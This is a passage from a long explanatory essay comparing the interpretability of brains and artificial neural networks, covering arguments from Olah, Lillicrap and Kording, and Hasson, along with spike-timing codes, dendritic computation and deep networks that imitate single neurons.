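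The post then attributes most of the remaining difficulty to what the networks learn. Because people write about so many real and imaginary things, any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must represent an enormous range of things. The post predicts that such a system would be hard to interpret at first, whatever it was made of. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that brains are harder to interpret, since a person's brain must also represent an enormous range of things. Only the argument that artificial networks operate in step and have weights anyone can read suggests that they are easier to interpret.

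Structure probably matters more than the post suggests. One reader objected that language models store information in strange, overlapping ways that make them very hard to analyze, and the author agreed that the post had sounded too optimistic. Some structures may also be easier to interpret than others even when they perform the same task. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that simple biological limits, such as that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing uses energy, lead to single cells with interpretable responses.

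Suppose a network has to represent two quantities, a and b. One unit could represent a and another b, or one could represent a + b and the other a − b. Both arrangements work because the next layer can undo the mixing, but the first is much easier to interpret. In a brain, the second also takes more energy. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so to represent a − b it would have to fire constantly at some baseline rate and drop below it when b is larger. An engineer could impose the same limits on an artificial network, so this advantage isn't unique to brains.

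### Differences that count against artificial networks

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* compares the two kinds of system from the standpoint of someone trying to interpret them, and its list is more mixed than Olah's:

| Difference | Which it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Artificial networks | Researchers can see every weight and activation and choose any input |
| Editing | Artificial networks | They can copy activity from one point in a text to another, or delete and swap whole layers |
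| Noise | Artificial networks | Activations are exact, and so is each unit's sum before it passes through the fixed function |
| Size | Artificial networks | The largest models of 2024 had at least a hundred times fewer units and weights than a brain |
| Loops | Brains | Circuits with loops suit methods that track how activity changes over time |
| Overlap | Brains | Information seems to be less densely tangled |
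| Layout | Brains | Brains have modules, and cells with similar responses often sit close together |
| Origins | Brains | Related species share principles of organisation, so researchers can compare them |

The entry on loops may seem to conflict with McCulloch and Pitts's finding that loops made their nets harder to analyse. They wanted a logical formula for each cell, whereas the methods in the table describe the joint activity of many cells. Those methods are hard to apply to transformers, the design behind most language models.

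The smaller size of artificial networks may both help and hinder interpretation. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and store what they learn in fewer connections than a brain has, which could partly explain why their information is so tangled. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also suggests that some of the differences could make it harder to tie a function to one part of an artificial network than to one part of a brain. The difference in layout is less certain, because modules sometimes develop in ordinary artificial networks without anyone designing them.

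Most of the entries that favour artificial networks concern how easily researchers can examine the system, while those that favour brains concern how the system is organised. Brains might therefore prove easier to interpret if researchers could record one in full. Researchers are unlikely to test this in a mammal soon, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

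### How far the advantages reach today's models

Shared weights are the only item on Olah's list that makes the network itself simpler, and language models benefit much less from them. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so researchers don't have to study a separate copy of each unit for each word. But it has no equivalent of the thousand units that covered early vision in InceptionV1. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had about 4.7 million distinct units. Optimising an input is also harder with text, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

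The leading American laboratories don't release the weights of their strongest models. People outside these companies typically send in text and get text back, and they can't record a unit's activity, switch the unit off or edit a weight. In that respect they have less access to the model than a physiologist has to a mouse's brain. They can still study models whose weights are public, but what they learn about one model may not hold for another.

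Developers still have full access to networks whose weights they keep secret. In *Interpretability*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Batson (2026) reports that researchers there have traced some of their models' behaviour to specific vectors and matrices, though they still lack a strong theory of why training produces these structures. Keeping the weights secret doesn't make them more complicated, but it means fewer people can look for explanations or check the ones the company publishes, which removes much of the benefit of having many researchers study one network.

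In a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah still argued that language models are easier to study than brains. He added that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist who heard the talk largely agrees with both points but thinks Olah misjudged the audience, many of whom want to understand animals more than intelligence in general. The second point is less certain than the first. Researchers might fail with language models because the information in them is so tangled, and still make progress with brains by using clues that the models lack, such as the layout of the cortex or the similarities between species.

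## The view that both are hard for the same reason

On this third view, brains and artificial networks are both hard to interpret mostly because they have learned a huge amount of detail from a complicated world, and that detail has no short summary, whether it is stored in synapses or in a file. If so, the advantages on Olah's list would matter less, though a brain could still be harder to interpret in practice because nobody can record all of it.

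### A short recipe and a long result

A programmer can define an image recogniser in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn what each line does. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it uses them to distinguish cats from dogs. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that missing data can't be the reason. They think the trained network can't be compressed into anything short enough for a person to grasp.

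Lillicrap and Kording illustrate their point with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known set of rules like this. People have long tried to write one in instruction books, but any short list leaves out rules that matter a great deal. Experiments don't help much with a problem of this size either. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable options at each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. If each experiment halves the possibilities by answering a yes-or-no question, it would take more than 5,000 experiments to narrow them to one.

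A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and so does one that recognises objects. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of object. Engineers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier to interpret.

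Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that if people really understood a powerful network, they could write it directly as a program, without training it. Cammarata and colleagues met that standard for part of an image network, which they rebuilt from scratch, but nobody has done the same for a whole language model.

On this account, people can understand only a network's architecture (its layout), its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording suspect the same is true of brains. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, while a brain has something like 10¹⁵ synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, specifying them individually would take over 100,000 times more information than the genome can hold. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Someone with a wiring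 map, for example, would study the large-scale anatomy and the recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably set, rather than exactly which cells connect to each other.

Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, like the physics of gases. Nobody can describe the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure predict its behaviour well. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. They accept that a rough summary might predict eye movements well enough to be useful, but doubt that any summary could recognise objects as a brain does.

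An interpretability researcher wants to know why a network called this particular picture a dog, but the recipe explains only how the network came to recognise dogs. It can also mislead people about what the network does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. Many of these networks rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The engineers knew the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, but somebody had to test the trained networks to find this out.

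### Fitting without rules

Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network would take too many rules to describe. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) doubt that it uses rules at all. They think brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting a vast number of connections until their behaviour fits a dense sample of experience, and then handle each new case according to how close it is to old ones. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million connections to adjust, based on about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each.

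To demonstrate the idea, they trained a network of 902 units and about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a smooth curve that rises and falls at regular intervals. These points lay between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. They then had it predict the curve's height at new points between −15 and 15. The network did as well as the formula for the wave inside the original range but badly outside it. A formula with one adjustable number would have been right everywhere.

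Hasson and colleagues then made the curve follow a random path on either side of the sine wave, so that no simple formula described the whole curve. After they retrained the network on 30,000 points from the full range, it predicted new points accurately across that range, where the sine formula would have failed. They think the real world is more like this second curve.

A researcher who searched the first network for a sine wave would find one, but only because the training data contained it. Hasson and colleagues suspect that neuroscientists often misread their results in this way. An experimenter might show an animal stripes of different widths, find cells whose firing tracks the width, and conclude that the brain represents width, when the result mostly reflects the design of the experiment.

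Another experiment they describe, by Zhang and colleagues, also suggests that the data matter. A network learned to label a set of images with nearly 100% accuracy whether the labels were correct or random, but it could label new images only if it had trained on correct labels. The architecture, objective and learning rule were the same both times. This supports the idea that much of what a network becomes is due to the world it learns from. It also means that the architecture, objective and learning rule explain little without the data, which nobody can summarise.

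Hasson and colleagues conclude that artificial networks are "glass boxes" because people choose the architecture and the objective, supply the examples and can read every weight. In their view, the networks seem opaque only to someone who insists on finding human-readable rules inside. They compare this with evolution, where a few principles explain how species arise. Biologists can't predict which species will exist in a million years, but they don't conclude that they fail to understand evolution. That seems a fair standard for a theory of learning, but it sets the interpretability question aside. Knowing how a network learned doesn't explain how the trained network works, just as a biologist who understands natural selection still has to examine a heart to learn how it pumps.

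### The same obstacles in both fields

More recent arguments for this view rely less on compression and more on methods that run into the same trouble in both fields. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025) observes that a decade of better recordings has not produced a theory linking neural activity to intelligent behaviour. Such a theory may even have become harder to reach as neuroscientists moved from tightly controlled tasks to studying freely behaving animals.

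Brains and artificial networks are hard to interpret partly because a brain cell, like many artificial units, often responds to several things at once. Some dopamine cells, for example, signal both how valuable an event is and how much it stands out. Ba and his collaborators separated these two signals with a program called DUNL, which treats a cell's activity as the sum of a few response shapes, each with its own timing and strength. DUNL is a kind of sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity as a small number of active features. AI researchers use other sparse autoencoders on language models. In both fields, a person typically has to label the features, and Ba asks whether they are the true components.

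Ba suggests studying brains and artificial networks on puzzles and games, where clear rules narrow down the algorithms either might use. This could help, though Go has clear rules and no known short strategy.

The Transmitter's essay *Trading places* discusses experiments that switch off parts of a system. To understand a circuit completely, researchers may have to silence units in combination, and in the worst case the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of units. Thirty units allow more than a billion combinations. Real circuits may require fewer experiments than the worst case, but nobody knows how many fewer. Researchers can also be misled about where a function is. They may identify a group of units as responsible for a behaviour, then find that they can change that behaviour by altering weights outside the group. Neuroscientists depend on similar experiments in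 systems that are much harder to reach, and such methods have already failed to explain a microprocessor.

He and colleagues describe another shared obstacle: different mechanisms can do the same job. Small biological circuits can perform the same function with very different patterns of connections, and language models have more than one mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt. An explanation that is correct for one animal or model may therefore be wrong for another.

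The two fields may not solve their shared problem together. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo about the fields' diverging paths. Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist known for a method of analysing networks with loops, and he has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta. According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

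### Networks that turn out to be readable

Researchers sometimes find short mechanisms inside trained networks, so learning doesn't always produce a tangle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an effect called grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples. Then it abruptly starts getting new ones right, and measures of its internal complexity typically fall, as though it had replaced its memorised examples with something shorter.

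Grokking is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view, because the classic examples involve small tasks such as arithmetic, which have a short solution, as tic-tac-toe does. It is harder to reconcile with the view of Hasson and colleagues, because the network seems to have found a rule and not just filled the gaps between examples. They also wrote in 2020 that artificial networks "fail miserably" when they have to generalise across contexts, which is much less true of today's models.

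InceptionV1 poses a more serious problem for the view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% were. If this holds up, the task can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret, because the task stayed the same.

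Other researchers are less convinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Even if Cammarata is right, labelling every unit wouldn't produce a compact description, because a million readable units would need a million labels and an account of how they interact. But understanding a network may not require a compact description. Nobody can hold all of a large operating system in mind, yet programmers can find and fix its faults by looking up the parts they need. Lillicrap and Kording say that compactness has been necessary for understanding "so far", and leave open whether people could learn to reason about systems that lack it.

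### What evolution and development add

Engineers usually start training from random weights, whereas an animal is born with much of its wiring in place. The retina's circuits are fixed, and many other circuits in insects and mammals are ready to work at birth. Hasson and colleagues reply that evolution is also a blind fitting process that works over generations instead of a lifetime. This is a good reason not to expect elegant design in a retina, but inherited circuits may still be less tangled than learned ones, because whatever the genes specify has to fit into those 6 billion bits.

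Lillicrap and Kording partly agree. They expect anatomy and learning rules to be easier to describe than what a brain has learned. They also concede that if real brains are strongly modular, approximately linear or very noisy, they might be easier to understand than artificial networks.

Brains also learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do, as He and colleagues note, whereas direct fit needs dense examples. Hasson and colleagues argue that the brain's input is richer than people assume, and cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. But GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, which would take a child hundreds of years to hear at that rate. The comparison isn't exact, because children also see, touch and get corrected, but the gap is large enough to suggest that brains rely more on their built-in structure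 or their learning rule.

He and colleagues still think the two systems belong in one framework, and they borrow Marr's, which separates what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. A cash register, for example, computes addition. Its algorithm might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry any surplus to the left, and either gears or a chip could perform those steps. A brain and an artificial network could likewise match at one level and differ at another, so anyone who claims they are alike should specify the level.

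They also list ways the analogy misleads. Brain cells come in many types and exchange many chemicals, so a brain could carry out the same algorithm in many ways. The line between algorithm and physical parts may therefore be clearer in a brain than in an artificial network, whose units are simple. A brain cell's role can also change from one situation to the next. Engineers can choose how noisy their system is, while neuroscientists cannot. Researchers still debate whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation. If synapses instead adjust mainly to nearby signals, brains may be more modular, which would make it easier to connect an algorithm to particular cells.

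### What the view predicts

If the task determines the difficulty, a brain circuit and an artificial network that do the same job should be about equally hard to explain once researchers have complete data on both. Lillicrap and Kording cite the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, as a case where the world is simple and people can build good models. A small artificial network trained on the same task should also be easy to explain, while an image classifier and the visual cortex should both be hard. People who think modules or sparse connections make brains readable would instead expect the brain circuit to be easier to explain, and people who think simple, synchronized units make a system readable would expect the artificial network to be easier.

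The view also predicts that a complete recording of a mouse's brain would not make it much easier to interpret. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised this possibility by pointing to artificial networks. Researchers know even the learning rule and full training history of these networks, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand them. The view would be wrong if complete recordings made the mouse's behaviour easy to explain, as the amplifier did for the signals in Adrian's nerve fibres.

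The easiest test of this view is to change only the architecture and keep the task and data the same. If the view is right, the change should make little difference to how readable the network is. Cammarata's result for InceptionV1 counts against the view, at least in its simplest version. The result is compatible with a more modest version, in which the task sets a minimum length for any full explanation and the architecture affects how much longer the explanation has to be.

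## Whether a spiking neuron is a binary unit

The complexity of a network's units may also affect how long an explanation of the network has to be. The argument from spikes assumes that a nerve cell has only two states, which would make it about as simple as a unit can be. John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, examined this assumption in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), a set of lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957. He called the nervous system "prima facie digital" (digital at first sight) because an impulse is either present or absent and can therefore stand for a 1 or a 0. He then gave several reasons why this description might not hold up on closer inspection.

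### The pulse and the message

A nerve impulse is nearly the same whatever sets it off, so von Neumann was willing to treat the pulse itself as binary. But sense organs signal a stronger stimulus by firing faster, usually between 50 and 200 impulses a second, so the message is a frequency, which can take many values.

Computers store numbers as strings of digits, and losing one digit can change the number a lot. The binary number 1000001 stands for 65, but if the first 1 drops out, the number becomes 1. If a nerve fibre sends 65 impulses and one gets lost, 64 still arrive and the message has hardly changed. Von Neumann thought this way of sending numbers made the nervous system more reliable but less precise. He estimated that impulse frequencies could convey numbers to only two or three decimal places, whereas he would have expected a machine doing such complicated work to need ten or twelve.

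He also doubted that a cell's rule for firing was always a simple threshold. A cell with hundreds of synapses might respond to some combinations of active synapses and not to others, depending on their positions on the cell. In that case, he thought, anyone counting the brain's basic working parts should count synapses instead of cells, which could make the total 10 to 100 times larger.

Warren McCulloch, who had helped turn the all-or-none law into a logic of nerve nets, later worked out with Donald MacKay how much information a single connection could convey in principle. In *The limiting information capacity of a neuronal link*, MacKay and McCulloch (1952) compared two ways of using the same impulses. A binary code divides time into equal slots, and each slot conveys one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) by containing an impulse or not. An interval code uses the exact time between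 successive impulses.

The delay at a synapse varies by only about 0.05 milliseconds, so a receiver might be able to distinguish gaps between impulses that differ by that much. A typical sensory fibre fires about 50 times a second, so its gaps average 20 milliseconds. They might range from 4 to 36 milliseconds, which allows 32 ÷ 0.05 = 640 distinguishable lengths. If these are equally likely, each impulse could carry log₂ 640, or about 9.3, bits, and the fibre could carry nearly 500 bits a second. Even if timing were eight times less precise, an impulse could carry 6.3 bits. MacKay and McCulloch put the ceiling at between 1,000 and 3,000 bits a second for the fastest firing they considered.

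They attached little importance to the exact figures and thought it unlikely that the brain used either code as an engineer would. They concluded that efficiency gives no reason to expect the brain to be binary. Wall, Lettvin and colleagues later pointed out in *Factors Limiting the Maximum Impulse Transmitting Ability of an Afferent System* that estimates of the nervous system's capacity had assumed 800 to 1,000 impulses a second, a rate that nerves almost never reach in nature. This makes the highest estimates of maximum capacity unrealistic but doesn't affect the figure for a fibre firing 50 times a second.

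### Counting spikes and placing them

Neuroscientists usually frame the question as a choice between a rate code, in which only the number of spikes matters, and a timing code, in which their timing also matters. The binary cells of McCulloch and Pitts used a coarse timing code, because a spike at one time step meant something different from a spike at the next. A cell that is binary at every instant can therefore send information that a count of its spikes would miss.

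To see how much a count could miss, divide a tenth of a second into 100 bins of one millisecond, each long enough for at most one spike. Someone who only counts the spikes gets a number from 0 to 100. That is 101 possible values, so the count can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Now suppose that the cell always fires exactly five times. The count then conveys nothing, because it never changes, but the cell can still place its five spikes in many different ways:

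(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

Specifying one of the 75 million patterns takes about 26.2 bits, nearly four times as many as the spike count could carry even if the cell could fire in every bin. All these patterns have the same firing rate, so if other cells respond differently to them, an explanation based on rates leaves out most of what the cell conveys.

Real cells stay far below both ceilings, partly because no cell can keep firing every millisecond. MacKay and McCulloch thought 250 spikes a second was a reasonable limit for steady firing, which allows 26 different counts in a tenth of a second, or 4.7 bits. The count also varies by chance. If a cell fires at random moments and averages five spikes, it will fire fewer than three or more than seven about a quarter of the time, so nobody could reliably tell whether it was signalling five or six.

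Chance variation in timing does even more damage, because the number of patterns depends so heavily on precision. If spikes wander by several milliseconds from one occasion to the next, a receiver can only tell which wider bin each one fell into. With at most one spike per bin, the numbers for five spikes in a tenth of a second fall quickly:

| Width of a bin | Number of bins | Ways to place five spikes | Bits |
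|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 | 75,287,520 | 26.2 |
| 5 milliseconds | 20 | 15,504 | 13.9 |
| 10 milliseconds | 10 | 252 | 8.0 |

The patterns must also depend on the world to convey information about it. A cell that placed its five spikes at random would produce 26.2 bits of entropy, but its spikes would convey nothing about the stimulus. The counting argument therefore gives the most information a timing code could carry. Only experiments can show whether spike times repeat when the stimulus does, and whether anything in the body responds to them.

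### How precisely cortical cells fire

The idea of a rate code goes back to recordings like Adrian's, in which a nerve fibre fired faster the more its muscle stretched. A muscle's stretch often changes slowly, so counting the fibre's spikes over a fraction of a second captures most of the information it carries. Cells in the cortex receive thousands of inputs that can change much faster.

In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested how precisely a cortical neuron can time its spikes. They repeatedly injected the same current into a single neuron in a slice of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spike times varied between repetitions. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the spike times repeated to within less than a millisecond. A constant current brings the voltage slowly up to threshold, so a small disturbance can greatly shift the moment of crossing, but a sudden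 rise in current carries the voltage across almost at once.

This shows that the spike-generating machinery adds little noise of its own. It doesn't show that spike times repeat in a living brain, where nobody can guarantee that a cell gets the same input twice. London, Roth and colleagues studied this question in the whisker area of the rat cortex in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010). From recordings in living rats, they estimated that one extra spike in one cell causes about 28 extra spikes among the cells it connects to. A single added spike also produced a detectable rise in the firing rate of the surrounding network.

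Each of those 28 spikes can cause more, so even a tiny difference in activity spreads quickly. London and colleagues estimate from a theoretical analysis that this makes a cell's voltage fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus, which is large compared with the roughly 15 millivolts between rest and threshold. Noise of this size shifts a spike by roughly 2 to 4 milliseconds if the voltage is climbing towards threshold at 1 millivolt per millisecond, but by less than half a millisecond if it is climbing ten times as fast.

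A timing code could therefore still work if the inputs arrived in large, sudden bursts, such as when many cells fired together. London and colleagues found such events very rare in their recordings and concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* takes the opposite side in the wider dispute and criticises earlier models in which many small, unrelated inputs make the voltage drift at random up to threshold. Those models predict small, steady fluctuations, but some recordings from living animals show quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps, as synchronized inputs would produce.

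The two sides may be describing the cortex at different moments. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the whisker area of mice that were moving their whiskers to touch things. More than 70% of the spikes in these cells came within millisecond-scale windows after a whisker made contact. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would if the cells fired at random, and often as little as possible. Some variation is unavoidable because a cell can't fire a fraction of a spike. A cell that averages 0.3 spikes per touch varies least if it fires once on three touches out of ten and stays silent on the rest.

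The cells that Hires and colleagues studied are in layer 4, which receives much of the cortex's input from the thalamus. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, found something similar in a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex. Without outside input, the simulated tissue was chaotic, and chance variation in the release of chemicals at synapses soon made two runs from the same starting point diverge. But even weak input from the thalamus could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times.

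Precise timing in the cortex therefore seems most likely just after a sharp event such as a touch. To explain how the cortex handles that event, a researcher may have to describe activity millisecond by millisecond for a short while. Otherwise, the exact spike times are more likely to be noise that an explanation can leave out.

### Spike timing in songbird muscles

Repeatable timing is useful to an animal only if something responds to it. Muscles are a good place to check because they turn spikes into behaviour. Srivastava, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Motor control by precisely timed spike patterns*, studied the muscles that Bengalese finches use to breathe out. A breath takes about half a second to a second, so breathing has no obvious need for precise spike timing.

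They placed a thin, flexible electrode array on the muscle and recorded single motor units, each made up of the muscle fibres that one nerve cell drives. They also measured air pressure in the breathing system and subtracted the average breath, leaving only the small differences between breaths. In seven of eight birds, the timing of a unit's spikes carried significant information about these differences, about as much as the number of spikes did.

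The clearest comparison used groups of three spikes in which the first and third were 20 milliseconds apart. The middle spike came either 10 or 12 milliseconds after the first. Both patterns have the same number of spikes over the same interval, so they have the same firing rate. One bird produced the 10-millisecond pattern 23,991 times and the 12-millisecond pattern 11,558 times. The average pressure that followed differed between the two patterns in all six birds with enough data.

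The difference was small. In the bird for which Srivastava and colleagues give a figure, the two averages were at most about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If both patterns were equally common, someone guessing from the pressure at that moment which one had occurred would be right only about 52% of the time. But many motor units control each breath, so a large effect from just one would be surprising.

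The recordings also did not show whether the timing caused the change in pressure or whether both had some other cause. Srivastava and colleagues therefore stimulated bundles of muscle fibre from five birds in a dish, using three electrical pulses in the same two patterns. Moving the middle pulse by 2 milliseconds changed the force. When they stimulated the muscle in six anaesthetized birds, the same shift also changed the pressure. They then tried nine positions for the middle pulse, from 2 to 18 milliseconds after the first pulse, and the resulting pressures all differed significantly from one another.

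These experiments show that a muscle responds to a shift of 2 milliseconds, but not how much a living bird relies on such small shifts. A shock to the muscle probably activates many fibres together, and researchers don't yet know how closely the motor units synchronize when the bird breathes naturally.

Timing may matter more in movement than in sensation. According to *Millisecond-scale motor encoding in a cortical vocal area* (2014), spike times measured to the millisecond in a part of the songbird brain that controls song carry about ten times as much information about the upcoming sound as firing rates do. In sensory systems, spike times often carry only about twice as much information as firing rates.

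A timing code like the one in the breathing muscle isn't especially hard to explain. Spikes less than about 20 milliseconds apart produce more force together than the sum of their separate forces, and the effect grows as they get closer. Moving the middle spike nearer to the first therefore makes pressure peak earlier and higher. Discovering this takes better recordings than measuring a firing rate does, but a researcher doesn't need to catalogue 75 million patterns, because one rule about gaps covers a great many of them.

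### Computation in the dendrites

A neuron may also combine its inputs in a more complicated way than the weighted sum in an artificial unit. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes early evidence from Poirazi and Mel in 2003. To predict the firing rate of a realistic model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, they needed an artificial network with at least two layers. The first layer represented the dendrites, each of which transformed its own inputs before passing them on, and the second represented the threshold at the cell body.

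A two-layer network can compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active, but a single artificial unit can't. Suppose a unit fires whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and each input x is 0 or 1. To compute XOR, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so b must be zero or less. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then also above zero. Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the unit fire when both inputs are on, when XOR is false.

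*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) describes a previously unknown type of electrical pulse, recorded from dendrites in living slices of human cortex. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the pulses continued when the researchers stopped sodium from entering the dendrites but ceased when they blocked calcium. Unlike the spike in the axon, which is all-or-none, these pulses are largest when the input barely reaches threshold and get smaller as the input grows.

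If two groups of synapses are each strong enough to reach threshold alone, either one sets off a large pulse, but both together overshoot and the pulse shrinks:

| Input X | Input Y | Pulse in the dendrite |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | none |
| on | off | large |
| off | on | large |
| on | on | small or none |

Gidon and colleagues recorded the pulses directly, but the XOR result came from a computer model based on the recordings. The cell as a whole also may not compute XOR. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describe the dendrite as computing XOR while the cell body computes something closer to an ordinary "or", firing when one or more of its dendritic inputs reaches threshold. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's colleagues, notes in a news report republished by ECN Berlin that researchers don't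 know how the pulses behave in a working brain, and that they know almost nothing about such dendrites in species other than humans and rodents.

XOR alone makes a cell only slightly harder to explain, because "fires for X or Y but not both" is still a short description. The finding matters more for anyone who assumes that a cell has one threshold and that stronger excitation always brings it closer to firing. They would test each input separately, find that each excites the dendrite, and wrongly predict that both together excite it more.

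### Imitating one cell with a network

A more general way to measure a cell's complexity is to find how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) presents a study that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They trained networks to predict whether a simulated cell would fire in each millisecond, given the spikes that had recently arrived at its synapses.

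They began with a simple simulated cell that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough to imitate it. The unit's weights were easy to read and matched how the simulated cell works. They were positive for excitatory synapses, negative for inhibitory ones, and smaller for earlier spikes.

They then used a much more realistic simulation, based on a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, that included the cell's branching shape and the electrical behaviour of its membrane. They ran it for more than 200 hours of simulated time with random inputs. Ordinary fully connected networks couldn't imitate it. The first network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 units, with each unit repeated across time, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

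Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors. An ordinary excitatory receptor lets in current whenever its synapse is active. An NMDA receptor lets in much more current if the voltage around it is already high, so its effect depends on whether neighbouring synapses have been active too. Its current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. A group of active synapses on the same branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same number scattered across the cell.

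When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and raised the input to keep the average firing rate the same, a network with a single hidden layer was enough:

| Simulated cell | A network that imitated it | Input history it used |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cell that sums its inputs and leaks | one hidden unit | 80 milliseconds |
| Realistic cell without NMDA receptors | one layer of 128 units | 43 milliseconds |
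| Realistic cell with NMDA receptors | seven layers of 128 units | 153 milliseconds |

To check that the contrast didn't depend on a single network, the researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes. A network passed if, given one random millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, it gave the first a higher chance of a spike at least 99.1% of the time. For the cell with NMDA receptors, the networks that passed had between five and eight layers. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change the exact numbers, but the realistic cell with NMDA receptors remained harder to imitate than the one without.

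*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) gives a good reason not to conclude from this that a brain cell is equivalent to a deep network. A cell has a memory, because its voltages and chemical concentrations take time to fade. Beniaguev's network had none, so it had to recompute everything from the last 153 milliseconds of input. Spieler and colleagues trained a model with its own slowly fading memory to imitate the same simulated cell. It passed the same test with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about 8,000.

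The depth therefore came partly from using an unsuitable model to imitate the cell. An ordinary artificial unit with as many inputs as the simulated cell, 1,278, would have 1,279 adjustable numbers, so by this measure the cell is about six times as complicated. The comparison is rough because the artificial unit does not account for time, but it suggests that each cell is much simpler than a deep network.

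The smaller imitator still didn't reduce to a weighted sum. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 20 separate memory values and had to combine its inputs in a strongly nonlinear way. It predicts a cell's behavior without fully explaining it, because they didn't design its individual numbers to correspond to anything in the biology.

Smaller pieces of a cell can be easier to understand. Beniaguev and colleagues also simulated one dendritic branch with nine synapses, and an artificial network with four hidden units imitated it well. Each unit responded to a recognisable pattern, such as recent activity near the cell body or inputs that arrived in order from the far end of the branch towards the body. Someone could describe the branch in a few sentences, but a whole cell has many branches that affect one another.

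Human neurons may be more complicated than rat neurons. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues review, networks of any given depth imitated human cells from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than they imitated the corresponding rat cells. The human cells could also produce about 25 NMDA-driven pulses at once in different parts of their dendrites, compared with 14 for the rat cells.

All of these tests used simulated cells, many with random inputs, and the aim was to capture everything the cell might do. A cell in a working brain might receive a much narrower range of inputs, in which case a simpler description might be good enough. Nobody can yet check this directly, because it would require recording from thousands of synapses on one living cell at once.

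### Signals that aren't spikes

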